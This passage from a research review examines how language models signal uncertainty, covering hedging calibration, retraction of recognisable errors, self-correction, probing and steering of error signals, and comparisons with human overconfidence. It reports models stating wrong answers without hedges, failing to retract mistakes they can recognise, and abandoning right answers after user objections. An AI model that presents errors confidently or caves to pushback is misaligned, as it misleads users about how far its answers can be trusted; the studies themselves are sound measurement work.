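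The full measure separated model text from human text with an AUROC of 0.87. Without the division by average entropy, the AUROC fell to 0.60, and on two of the seven datasets it was below 0.5, meaning the human texts had the larger swings. Average entropy alone reached 0.81, so the greater overall predictability of model text probably explains much of the full measure's success. The full measure reached only 0.56 on answers to biomedical questions, where technical terms make human writing fluctuate in a similar way.

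The choice of measure also mattered in an earlier comparison. *To Burst or Not to Burst* (Sasse, Sarioglu Kayi and colleagues, 2024) compared text generated by LLaMA 13B with text generated by Vicuna 13B, a version of LLaMA trained for chat. Relative to its average, the probability of the chosen tokens varied less in Vicuna's text than in LLaMA's (0.58 against 0.86), but their rank in the model's list of candidates varied more (9.7 against 7.9).

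Each of these scores reduces a whole text to a single number, so none of them shows whether uncertainty rises or falls between the beginning and the end. Chakrabarti tracked the writing model's probabilities token by token around the first unsupported claim in an answer. Entropy jumped at that point and lost half of the increase within one token. The model's disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve, which is still only a few words.

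A second measurement used semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim scored 28% to 34% lower than those that came first in a run. The model's answers were therefore more consistent for later errors than for the first. If its wording followed its internal confidence, it would hedge the first error and state the later ones more firmly.

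Entropy at a token measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, which can differ from its uncertainty about a fact. After "the National Lacrosse", entropy is low because the next token is almost certain to be "League", even in a sentence that wrongly says this league awards the Stanley Cup. The mistake came earlier, and the model is now completing a name. High entropy can be equally misleading, because the model may be choosing between wordings of the same answer, such as "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii".

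On structured tasks, token probabilities can be a poor guide to individual errors. Amit and colleagues used them to separate right items from wrong ones within the same answer, and for many models found AUROC values between 0.45 and 0.7. Larger units, such as whole lines, were easier to rank. Asking the models to state their confidence worked worse than using the probabilities. Because a table of numbers contains no hedges, we can infer little from these results about the wording of ordinary prose.

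### Where models put signs of doubt

The most detailed evidence on where signs of uncertainty appear in a text concerns fillers in text meant for software to read aloud. Companies test automated telephone agents by having a language model play the customer, and they want it to sound natural. *Prompts versus Rules*, by Wang, Khasanova and colleagues at the telephone software company Dialpad (2026), examined how well models follow instructions to hesitate.

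They took 299 points in earlier test calls and had three models write the caller's next turn at each point. In one condition they gave no instruction about hesitation, and in three others they asked for fillers, repeated words and false starts occasionally, in about half of the sentences, or in most of them. A fifth condition used the instructions from τ-Voice, a published test of voice agents. The table gives fillers per 1,000 words, with the share that fell on the first word of a turn in brackets.

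| Instruction | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 (0%) | 0 |
| Occasionally | 19 (67%) | 25 (18%) | 37 (53%) |
| About half of sentences | 33 (65%) | 75 (28%) | 64 (57%) |
| Most sentences | 35 (63%) | 74 (38%) | 75 (60%) |
| τ-Voice | 13 (72%) | 12 (36%) | 12 (61%) |

Without an instruction to do so, the models almost never wrote "um" or "uh", even though the text was one side of a telephone call. When instructed, gpt-4o-mini and Gemini put more than half of their fillers on the first word and wrote the rest of the turn fairly fluently. But gpt-5 placed most of its fillers later in the turn.

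Wang and colleagues call this placement unnatural, but they compared the models with a computer program rather than with recordings of people. At each gap between words in a finished turn, their program inserts a filler or repeats part of a word with a fixed probability. Only 11% to 16% of its fillers came at the start of a turn, because a turn has one first word and many later ones. People hesitate in both places, and without matched recordings no one can tell whether 60% is too high or 15% is too low.

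Another objection is that the models produced fewer fillers than requested. But gpt-5 and Gemini still produced 74 or 75 fillers per 1,000 words, more than the about 60 disfluencies of all kinds per 1,000 words that Shriberg counted in human telephone calls.

The models differ more clearly from people in self-repair. Longer self-repairs are common in human speech, but none of the models produced any, even though the instructions asked for false starts. The models did repeat words, with Gemini doing so up to 33 times per 1,000 words. The program could not make longer self-repairs either.

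If fillers reflected difficulty, they should cluster in the turns that were hard to answer. Wang and colleagues divided the variance of the number of fillers per turn by its average, which gives 1 when fillers fall at random at a constant rate and more than 1 when they cluster. The models' ratios were between 0.6 and 1.0, so their fillers were spread at least as evenly as random ones would be. The program's ratios were between 1.15 and 1.29, but it has no information about difficulty. Its fillers probably cluster because long turns have more gaps to fill. No one checked whether the models' fillers came before lower-confidence answers.

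Fillers in short telephone turns are also a poor substitute for hedges in long answers. Hyland counted where in an article researchers hedge, but there are no comparable counts for model prose. Researchers could start with the long answers in which Chakrabarti had every claim checked, rate how confident each sentence sounds, and plot both the ratings and the error rate from the first claim to the last.

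## Whether hedges match what models know

Hedges help readers only if they appear more often on wrong claims than on correct ones. Tao and colleagues found that models do better at this when the prompt tells them to hedge if unsure, but few users write such prompts, so most readers see only the hedges that models produce by default.

### Hedges that models write without an instruction

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied these default hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* by putting 142 factual questions to five models with publicly available weights. Each question had a clear version and an underspecified version, which left out the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers judged whether the answers were correct and how sure they sounded.

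The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The share of wrong answers counted as unhedged ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. The hedges carried some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones.

The AUROC was nevertheless only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, mainly because hedges were rare. If we pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random, the chance that neither contains a hedge is 0.753 × 0.889, or about 67%, and in those pairs hedging can't help a reader tell which answer is right.

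The 75.3% figure also depends on how answers were coded. Sadi and colleagues labeled answers "hedged" if they used wording such as "I think" or "might", "assertive" if they used wording such as "definitely", and "qualified" if they fell in between. The "qualified" level included both plain statements and answers containing "likely" or "generally". "It is likely hockey" therefore counted as unhedged, just like "It is hockey", although most linguists would call "likely" a hedge. The share of wrong answers with no sign of doubt could be well below 75.3%, but the three levels are too coarse to tell by how much.

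The two raters agreed only moderately at first on how sure the answers sounded. After rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again, they agreed on all 359 that both had scored. This shows that they applied the same rule, but not that the rule is a good one. Sadi and colleagues make this point about another of their labels. Both raters had marked replies like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as wrong answers, and the researchers later reclassified 247 replies that only asked for clarification or declined to answer.

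The prompt told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may also have discouraged hedging, since phrases like "I think" make an answer longer.

When the subject of a question was removed, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 34% of cases. Among the answers they did give, the share that were wrong rose from 39% to 52%. To answer the question about "this chief", a model has to assume which chief is meant, and a careful person might begin "If you mean Geronimo". Only 27 of the 471 answers to underspecified questions stated such an assumption or noted that something was missing. The models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22% of their wrong answers to clear ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

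The models often recognised that a question was incomplete, but they mostly asked about it or answered as though nothing were missing. They rarely gave the kind of partly committed answer that hedges express.

These results compare hedges with whether the answers were correct. Sadi and colleagues had planned to test how consistent the answers were by repeating each question, but did not, so some of the unhedged wrong answers may accurately reflect the model's confidence, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has no internal uncertainty to express.

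### Whether models use hedges consistently in their own way

Most tests of faithfulness assume that "probably" means the same thing from a model as from a person, but a model could use hedges differently. If it wrote "perhaps" only when its internal confidence was about 0.8, the word would mislead new readers but inform anyone who had learned the pattern. People make similar allowances for a colleague who says "I guess" even when they are sure.

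Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for such habits. They define the marker internal confidence, or MIC, of an epistemic marker E as the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it uses that marker:

MIC(E) = (1/S) Σ conf(s)

The sum is over the S sentences s that contain E, and conf(s) comes from repeated sampling, much as in Yona and colleagues' test. Each model has a separate MIC for each marker and question set.

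Suppose a model writes three sentences with each of two markers on each of two subjects (the numbers are invented):

| Marker | Confidence in geography sentences | MIC, geography | Confidence in history sentences | MIC, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "I think" | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 |

"Probably" indicates more confidence than "I think" in both geography and history, but "probably" in a history answer indicates less confidence than "I think" in a geography answer. A reader who had learned from geography answers that "probably" means 0.8 confidence would be off by 0.3 on average in history.

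Liu and Cohan calculated MICs for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain, so their results concern hedging on request. For each model, they calculated the MICs from one part of a question set, then measured how far the model's confidence in new sentences was from the MIC of the marker used. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set and 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different set, where every model did worse.

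A small error on familiar questions is weaker evidence of a private scale than it seems. If a model were about 0.9 confident in nearly everything and chose its hedges at random, the MIC of every marker would be close to 0.9, and the errors would be small even though the hedges were unrelated to its confidence. A useful scale also needs markers with clearly different MICs.

The MICs were close together. Liu and Cohan measured the spread of MICs within each question set by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. It ranged from 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the average MIC were 0.9, a coefficient of 0.08 would mean a standard deviation of only 0.07. Larger models' MICs tended to be more stable but less distinct.

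Liu and Cohan argue that a lack of variety in the models' confidence didn't cause this narrow spread, because confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. But a range depends only on the two most extreme sentences, so a set with one sentence at 0, one at 1 and a thousand at 0.95 would have the full range. A better test would measure how much of the variation in confidence the markers account for.

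The order of the markers looked more stable. For 11 of the 13 models, the correlation between marker rankings on different question sets was at least 0.68. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of any hedge as a marker in its own right, and when they left it out, most of the correlations they highlight fell sharply:

| Model | Rank correlation, counting "no hedge" as a marker | Rank correlation, hedges only |
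|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

For most of these models, the presence of a hedge is a fairly steady signal, but the choice of hedge is not. Knowing that a model hedged is therefore more useful to a reader than knowing whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

MICs also tended to be higher on question sets where the model was more accurate, with correlations of up to 0.70. So "probably" indicates more confidence on an easy subject than on a hard one. Human hedges also shift with context, but Liu and Cohan did not test human writers, so we can't tell from their results whether people use hedges more consistently.

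They also tried telling four of the models in the prompt that they had good insight into their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that such prompts make hedging more faithful when researchers interpret the hedges as people do. Here the prompt moved the MICs even closer together, and Llama 3.1 8B's coefficient of variation fell from 0.29 to 0.13. The prompt may have changed how much the models hedged overall without making them better at choosing between hedges.

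### Four measures of confidence in seven languages

Nearly all of this research is in English. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) studied English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. They had GPT-5 mini write answers at different levels of confidence and recruited ten crowd workers per language. For each answer, the workers gave a lower and upper estimate of how likely the AI seemed to think it was to be right.

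The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures than most others to wording meant to sound very unsure, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures to wording meant to sound confident. Terranova and colleagues attribute this to differences in language and culture. But GPT-5 mini wrote different sentences in each language, and native speakers did not check all of them beforehand. The differences may instead arise because the model wrote firmer sentences in Italian than in Japanese.

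The width of the ranges, 22 to 29 percentage points, is harder to explain away. Even a single reader doesn't take a hedge to mean an exact probability, so Terranova and colleagues fitted a curve of possible values to each hedge instead of assigning it a single number.

They then gave multiple-choice questions to 23 versions of open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They measured each model's confidence in four ways:

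- the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen option
- how often ten sampled answers agreed
- the hedges in a worded answer, converted to probabilities using the crowd workers' readings
- a percentage that the model stated alongside its answer

The option probabilities were the best calibrated overall, followed by agreement among samples, hedges and stated percentages. The models were not always overconfident when they put their confidence into words, and some expressed less than 25% confidence in an answer chosen from four options, which is lower than chance.

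The ranking changed when the models had to answer without seeing the options. The average probability of the answer's tokens then had a calibration error of 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.49 for hedges, though both errors are very large. Terranova and colleagues suggest that token probabilities in free text partly reflect how fluent the wording is.

Instruction tuning made internal measures (option probabilities and agreement among samples) better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated. It improved the calibration of verbal measures (hedges and stated percentages). One reason is that stating confidence on request requires following instructions, which base models do poorly. A base model may have well-calibrated option probabilities and still give a nonsensical percentage when asked for one.

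The claims that instruction tuning damages calibration and that it improves calibration can both be true of the same models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that stated confidence and token probabilities measure different things, and that results vary with the task, subject and model.

Models' hedges were better calibrated in English than in every other language except French, where the difference was not significant. The gap remained after Terranova and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy. They tested fairly small models, and they converted hedges to probabilities using only 560 rated sentences across all seven languages.

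### Guessing and hedging in deployed chatbots

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading public chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It scored answers to 22 questions on five criteria, one of which covers whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges limitations.

Many of the answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The answers about regional rules needed a limit such as "in England", which a writer can add without being unsure of the rule. Adding "probably" would make these answers sound more cautious but would not tell a reader in Scotland that a different rule applies there.

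Full Fact also found a few clear inconsistencies between answers to the same question. In a laboratory test, such inconsistencies would suggest low internal confidence. They are weaker evidence of it in a deployed chatbot, whose answers may change because it finds different web pages from one day to the next or runs on a new version of the model.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks models for facts. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model could not answer correctly on which it guessed. The rate measures how readily a model answers when it doesn't know. It doesn't measure how sure the guesses sound, so it is not a measure of hedging, though it is easy to mistake for one.

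The guess rate treats "It is lacrosse" and "I think it is lacrosse, but I may be wrong" the same way, so a model that hedges every guess could have a higher rate than one that states its few guesses as certainties. The rate also leaves out how often a model fails. A model that guesses on 60% of 100 failed questions gives 60 wrong answers, while one that guesses on 10% of 700 gives 70.

The results from Sadi and colleagues show that guessing and hedging can change separately. By the same calculation, their five models guessed on about 96% of the clear questions they failed. They guessed on only about 51% of the underspecified questions they failed, because they often asked for clarification instead. The share of wrong answers with a hedge was nearly the same for both kinds of question.

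Researchers often count hedged and confident errors together. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

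Kim and colleagues propose calling only confident errors hallucinations and grouping "I'm not sure, but maybe lacrosse" with "I don't know". This grouping suits readers who want a warning that an answer may be wrong, but it wouldn't show how often a model hedges, because it combines hedging with declining to answer. To measure that, an evaluator has to count hedged and unhedged answers separately, among both right and wrong answers.

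Kim and colleagues also retested methods for detecting hallucinations. The methods flagged hedged replies more often than confident errors. A detector could therefore score well largely by finding mistakes in replies where the model had already expressed doubt.

### People and models on the same tasks

Comparing overconfidence in models with decades-old results on people is risky because confidence depends so much on the questions. It is better to give models and people the same task. Steyvers and Peters (2025) review the findings of such comparisons in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. Metacognition means judging one's own knowledge and performance.

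Confidence may arise in similar ways in people and language models. The psychologist Asher Koriat theorises that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another. Researchers estimate a model's internal confidence in a similar way, by sampling its answers repeatedly and checking how much they agree. This similarity would make the two kinds of confidence easier to compare, but other psychologists think that people form a separate judgement about their own thinking, which a model may not do unless a prompt asks for it.

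*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between people and chatbots. In its first three studies, both groups predicted the winners of American football games, predicted the winners of nine Oscars, and guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. They gave their confidence in each answer as a percentage, then estimated how many they had got right without seeing the results. The table compares these estimates with their actual scores, and the AUROCs are for the individual percentages.

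| Task | Who answered | Correct | Own estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football games | People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 0.52 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 0.55 |
| | Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0.60 |
| Oscars, out of 9 | People | 3.65 | 4.29 | 0.58 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 5.20 | 5.83 | 0.75 |
| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6.13 | 6.13 | 0.58 |
| Sketches, out of 20 | People | 12.38 | 12.87 | 0.79 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 16.07 | 0.76 |
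| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 14.40 | 0.74 |

Neither people nor chatbots were consistently better at estimating their own scores. For the football games, people's average estimate was very close to their average score, but only because overconfident and underconfident people cancelled each other out. The typical person was off by 16 percentage points, compared with 9 for ChatGPT.

ChatGPT may have achieved this with little ability to judge its individual predictions. Its estimates hardly varied from week to week, with a standard deviation of 2 points, compared with 17 among the people. Saying "about two-thirds" every week can be well calibrated without helping a listener decide which predictions to believe. ChatGPT's estimates separated its correct predictions from its incorrect ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.55, where 0.5 is chance).

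Steyvers and Peters caution that AUROC tends to rise with accuracy, so a difference in AUROC may only mean that one side was better at the task. This affects the Oscars result, where ChatGPT scored much higher than the people. The sketches allow a fairer comparison because ChatGPT and the people identified almost the same number. Their AUROCs were also similar. Gemini's AUROC on the sketches is unreliable because it got only about 28 of 600 guesses right.

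People and ChatGPT also tended to be confident about the same sketches. When results were averaged for each word drawn, the correlation between people and ChatGPT was 0.88 for confidence and 0.87 for accuracy. This could reflect features of the drawings, such as how recognisable an owl is, and needn't mean that people and ChatGPT judged their own guesses in the same way.

People and chatbots differed most clearly when they looked back at how they had done. Cash and colleagues asked the players to estimate their scores both before and after the 20 sketches. The first estimate followed a practice round of five sketches in which the players learned the right answers. The typical person was off by 2.95 sketches before the main round and 2.36 after it. ChatGPT's error rose from 1.47 to 3.67 and Gemini's from 9.10 to 13.47, because both raised their estimates after guessing. Carnegie Mellon University's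 *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an account of this research and the trivia studies, reports that only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how hard the task felt. A model has no such feeling to draw on, which would explain why its estimates failed to improve but not why they rose. The rise fits better with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model becomes more confident in an answer when it can see that the answer was its own. By the end of the game, each chatbot had 20 of its own guesses in its context and no feedback on them. Cash and colleagues did not test this explanation.

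*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) offers some indirect support. It found that models were less overconfident on difficult tasks when asked for their confidence separately from their answers.

The chatbots in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and each group of chatbot "participants" was one model answering repeatedly. Fifteen runs of ChatGPT on the Oscars show how much one model's answers vary, while the 106 people also differ in what they know about films. The average errors across runs and across people are therefore hard to compare directly.

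Some studies look for human patterns of confidence in models without also testing people. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, which stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a long-established human pattern called the hard-easy effect.

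Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. They varied the number of years to change the difficulty while keeping the question the same. American life tables give the true chance. The models' average confidence was 34% for guesses within one year, where the true chance was 10%, and 81% for guesses within 20 years, where the true chance was 92%.

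This resemblance is weak evidence that people and models judge their confidence in the same way, because anyone whose confidence changes too little with difficulty will show the effect. A person who reported 70% confidence in every answer would be overconfident on a test where 40% of their answers were right and underconfident on one where 90% were.

The five models sold as reasoning models did much better on this task. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the other six. They also gave round numbers less often, with multiples of five making up 61% of their figures, compared with 91% for the others. People also round, and a rounded figure such as "75%" can cover a range of probabilities, much as a word can.

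Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) followed the procedures of human experiments more closely, using reasoning problems with known answers. All five models they tested were overconfident. The abstract of a later version, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gives the overestimate as between 20% and 60%.

The psychologist Don Moore, who co-authored the study with Michael, has designed two studies that directly compare people and models. The first, Moore's (2026) *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, asks them for a spread of possible answers and checks whether it is narrower than the true spread. The second, described in the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, has people and models guess how others answered survey questions, as in the game show *Family Feud*, and then estimate their own and others' scores. It separates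 overestimating one's own score, exaggerating how one compares with others, and being too certain of an answer, which a single confidence rating can mix up. The platform's entries, posted so that researchers can forecast the outcomes, give no results for either study.

The same-task comparisons rely on numbers and leave out hedges in people's and models' own words. Michael and colleagues got 54 replies in which a model said something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", but had no rule for scoring them and dropped them. Researchers could compare spontaneous hedging by asking people and models to answer questions like Smith and Clark's in writing, and not mentioning confidence until afterwards.

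## Experiments on taking back a wrong statement

A model that states something false without a hedge can still warn the reader by retracting it a sentence later. To test for this, researchers let a model continue after a wrong statement without hinting that anything is wrong. More studies test the easier task of improving a finished answer when asked to check it. The request hints at a mistake, and the model can write a better answer without acknowledging one.

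### Revision on request

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) challenged early reports that models improve when they check their own work. They had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. In the earlier experiments, researchers had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as it matched. When the correct answers were used this way, GPT-4's score on grade-school maths problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without them, the score fell to 91.5% after one round of checking and 89.0% after two.

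If revision stops once an answer is right, no right answer gets changed, so the score can only rise. With this rule, GPT-3.5's score on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Each question has five options, so two random guesses among the remaining four would have fixed half the errors and brought the score to 87.9%. When GPT-3.5 had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, its score fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

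Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone gets models to correct their answers on general tasks. Revision worked when the model had dependable outside feedback, such as the result of running its code, or extensive training in correction. It also worked on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the answer splits into parts that the model can check separately.

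*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replied that revision succeeds when the temperature is zero and the prompt is unbiased. But Huang and colleagues had already tried this combination, telling models that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Llama 2's maths score fell from 62% to 36.5%, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 91.5% to 90%, or only three questions out of 200.

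Results for newer models are better, especially where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several tasks. In one, the model had to choose true or false for each variable to make a logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% on this task, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved from about 84% to about 85% on the same questions. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with solving each problem twice, so some of the gains may come from the extra working.

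A model can also correct a wrong answer without noticing the mistake. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, so it must have corrected many errors by producing a new answer without detecting that the old one was wrong.

When a model corrects an answer after a user objects, the correction may partly reflect a general readiness to give way. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) used three models' internal states to predict which wrong answers they would correct after an objection. When replies were cut short, the same predictor also identified which right answers the models would abandon, somewhat better than chance (AUROC 0.57 to 0.69).

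### Wrong answers that a model can recognise

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, removed the request to check. They also limited the test to mistakes that the model had enough knowledge to recognise, in four steps:

1. They asked a model a question such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected its answers. One answer was Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago.
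2. In a separate conversation, they asked the model about each person it had named, for example "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. They kept the wrong answers for which the model's replies contradicted the original question. They also kept right answers that the model's replies confirmed.
4. They repeated the original question, put the answer at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue.

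They ran this test on questions about birthplaces and professions, and on questions asking for a child of a celebrity's parent. They then calculated two scores:

retraction recall = wrong answers retracted / all wrong answers

retraction precision = wrong answers retracted / all answers retracted

Suppose a model has given 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and retracts 20 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones. Its recall is 20% and its precision is 80%. A model that retracted everything would have 100% recall but only 50% precision.

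| Model | Recall, birthplaces | Precision, birthplaces | Recall, celebrities | Precision, celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90% | 14.8% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88% | 2.9% | 97% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 99% | 1.5% | 88% |

These models' retractions were mostly justified, but the models failed to retract at least 74% of their recognisable mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, did considerably better, with 53% recall and 91% precision on the birthplace questions.

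Even these figures may overstate how often models admit a mistake. Another model judged the replies, and its instructions allowed it to count a reply as a retraction if the reply mentioned any fact that conflicted with the question. In one example it was given, a reply names Guus Hiddink as a football manager born in Sydney and adds that he was born in Melbourne, "near Sydney". That counts as a retraction, although the reply never says the answer is wrong.

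Recall also depends heavily on whether the model keeps writing after it gives a name. Llama 3.1 8B ended its reply immediately after the name in 74% of the birthplace cases, so it had no chance to retract it. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to finish the sentence, recall rose from 26% to 57%. Recall similarly varied with the wording of the question, from 46% for questions beginning "Can you name" to 6% for questions ending "Just name one".

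Early stopping can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5 7B almost never stopped after the name but retracted only 11% of its wrong answers. For Llama on the celebrity questions, adding "is" made no difference.

### What predicts a retraction

Yang and Jia considered two reasons why a model might leave a recognisable mistake uncorrected. It might represent the answer as true while writing it, or represent it as false and not say so. To find out which, they used a linear probe, a simple formula that reads a property from a model's hidden state. Given a hidden state h, the probe computes

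score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. They trained the probe on 2,400 general-knowledge answers, half of them wrong, so that right answers would score near 1 and wrong ones near 0. None of these examples involved a retraction. They then applied the probe to the hidden state just after each answer in the main test, and called the score the model's momentary belief.

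The probe was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones in the main test, but considerably better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Yang and Jia concluded that models mostly fail to retract because they represent the wrong answer as true at that moment, and that the knowledge contradicting it shows up only when someone asks for it. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model's confidence in an answer rises when it sees the answer as its own. Yang and Jia did not test that effect, however, because they did not compare the model's belief before and after it gave the answer.

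Ordinary measures of uncertainty predicted retraction barely better than chance. For Llama 3.1 8B on the birthplace questions, the AUROC was 0.518 for the entropy of the answer's tokens, 0.533 for disagreement among five sampled answers, and 0.505 for the spread of answers to each question. A model can be unsure what to answer without judging its answer to be wrong, or vice versa.

The questions are also poorly suited to these measures. Many politicians were born in New York City, so a model that names a different one each time may have no doubt about any of them. Questions with a single right answer, such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup, would be a fairer test of whether uncertainty leads to retraction.

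To test whether the signal causes retraction, Yang and Jia changed it directly, a technique called steering. They averaged the hidden states after right answers (h⁺) and after wrong ones (h⁻) in the probe's training questions, and took the difference, v = h⁺ − h⁻. As the model processed the last token of an answer in the main test, they shifted its hidden state by a multiple of v:

h′ = h ± αv

where α sets the strength. When they subtracted v, the models retracted more than 70% of all their answers. When they added it, retractions fell to nearly zero.

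Steering made models retract more, but not more selectively. On the birthplace questions, Llama's recall rose to 93% while its precision fell from 90% to 52%. About half of the answers in that test were wrong, so retracting at random would give close to the same precision.

"Belief" may be too strong a word for what the probe measures. The model also uses the hidden state after an answer to produce its next words, so the probe could be detecting that a denial is likely to follow. Yang and Jia trained a second probe on Llama, using right and wrong answers to the birthplace questions. It told them apart with 82% accuracy, so the hidden state contained information about correctness that the first probe had missed. Some of the right answers came from an answer key rather than the model, which may have made them easier to spot.

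Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, likewise found that models have information about their errors that they do not express in their text. Their probe predicted whether a model's step-by-step reasoning was correct with an AUROC of 0.95. The models' stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong reasoning and 4.87 for correct. But Yuan and colleagues could not use the probe's signal to fix the errors. Repairing a chain of reasoning may be harder than denying an answer, since the model has to find a better step.

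Steering did repair some solutions when Yang and Jia tried it on maths. They steered Llama near the first mistake in 188 of its wrong solutions. Steering towards "wrong" led to the correct final answer in 38% of cases, but steering towards "right" also did so in 18%. Nearly half of the improvement might therefore come from disturbing the model at that point, in either direction.

### The same error from the user and from the model

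Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* approaches the problem from the other side, by inserting errors that most models can easily correct. The blind spot is the share of accuracy lost when an error moves from the user's message to the model's own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors attributed to the user but only 20% of those in its own reply, its blind spot score is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. A score of zero means the source of the error makes no difference. The score depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a model that recovers from 8% and 2% also scores 0.75, although most of its failures would occur whoever made the error.

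Tsui tested 14 open models that do not write reasoning traces on three sets of errors. The first contains trivial mistakes, such as answering "3" to 1 + 1. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into worked solutions to school maths problems. The third contains wrong solutions that language models wrote for harder problems. The table shows how often, on average, the models reached the right answer.

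| Set of errors | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial (286) | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School maths (1,313) | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder maths (448) | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% but varied widely between models. On the trivial errors, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the mistakes in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%.

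Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on most sets. These models could therefore correct most of the inserted errors but did not do so unprompted.

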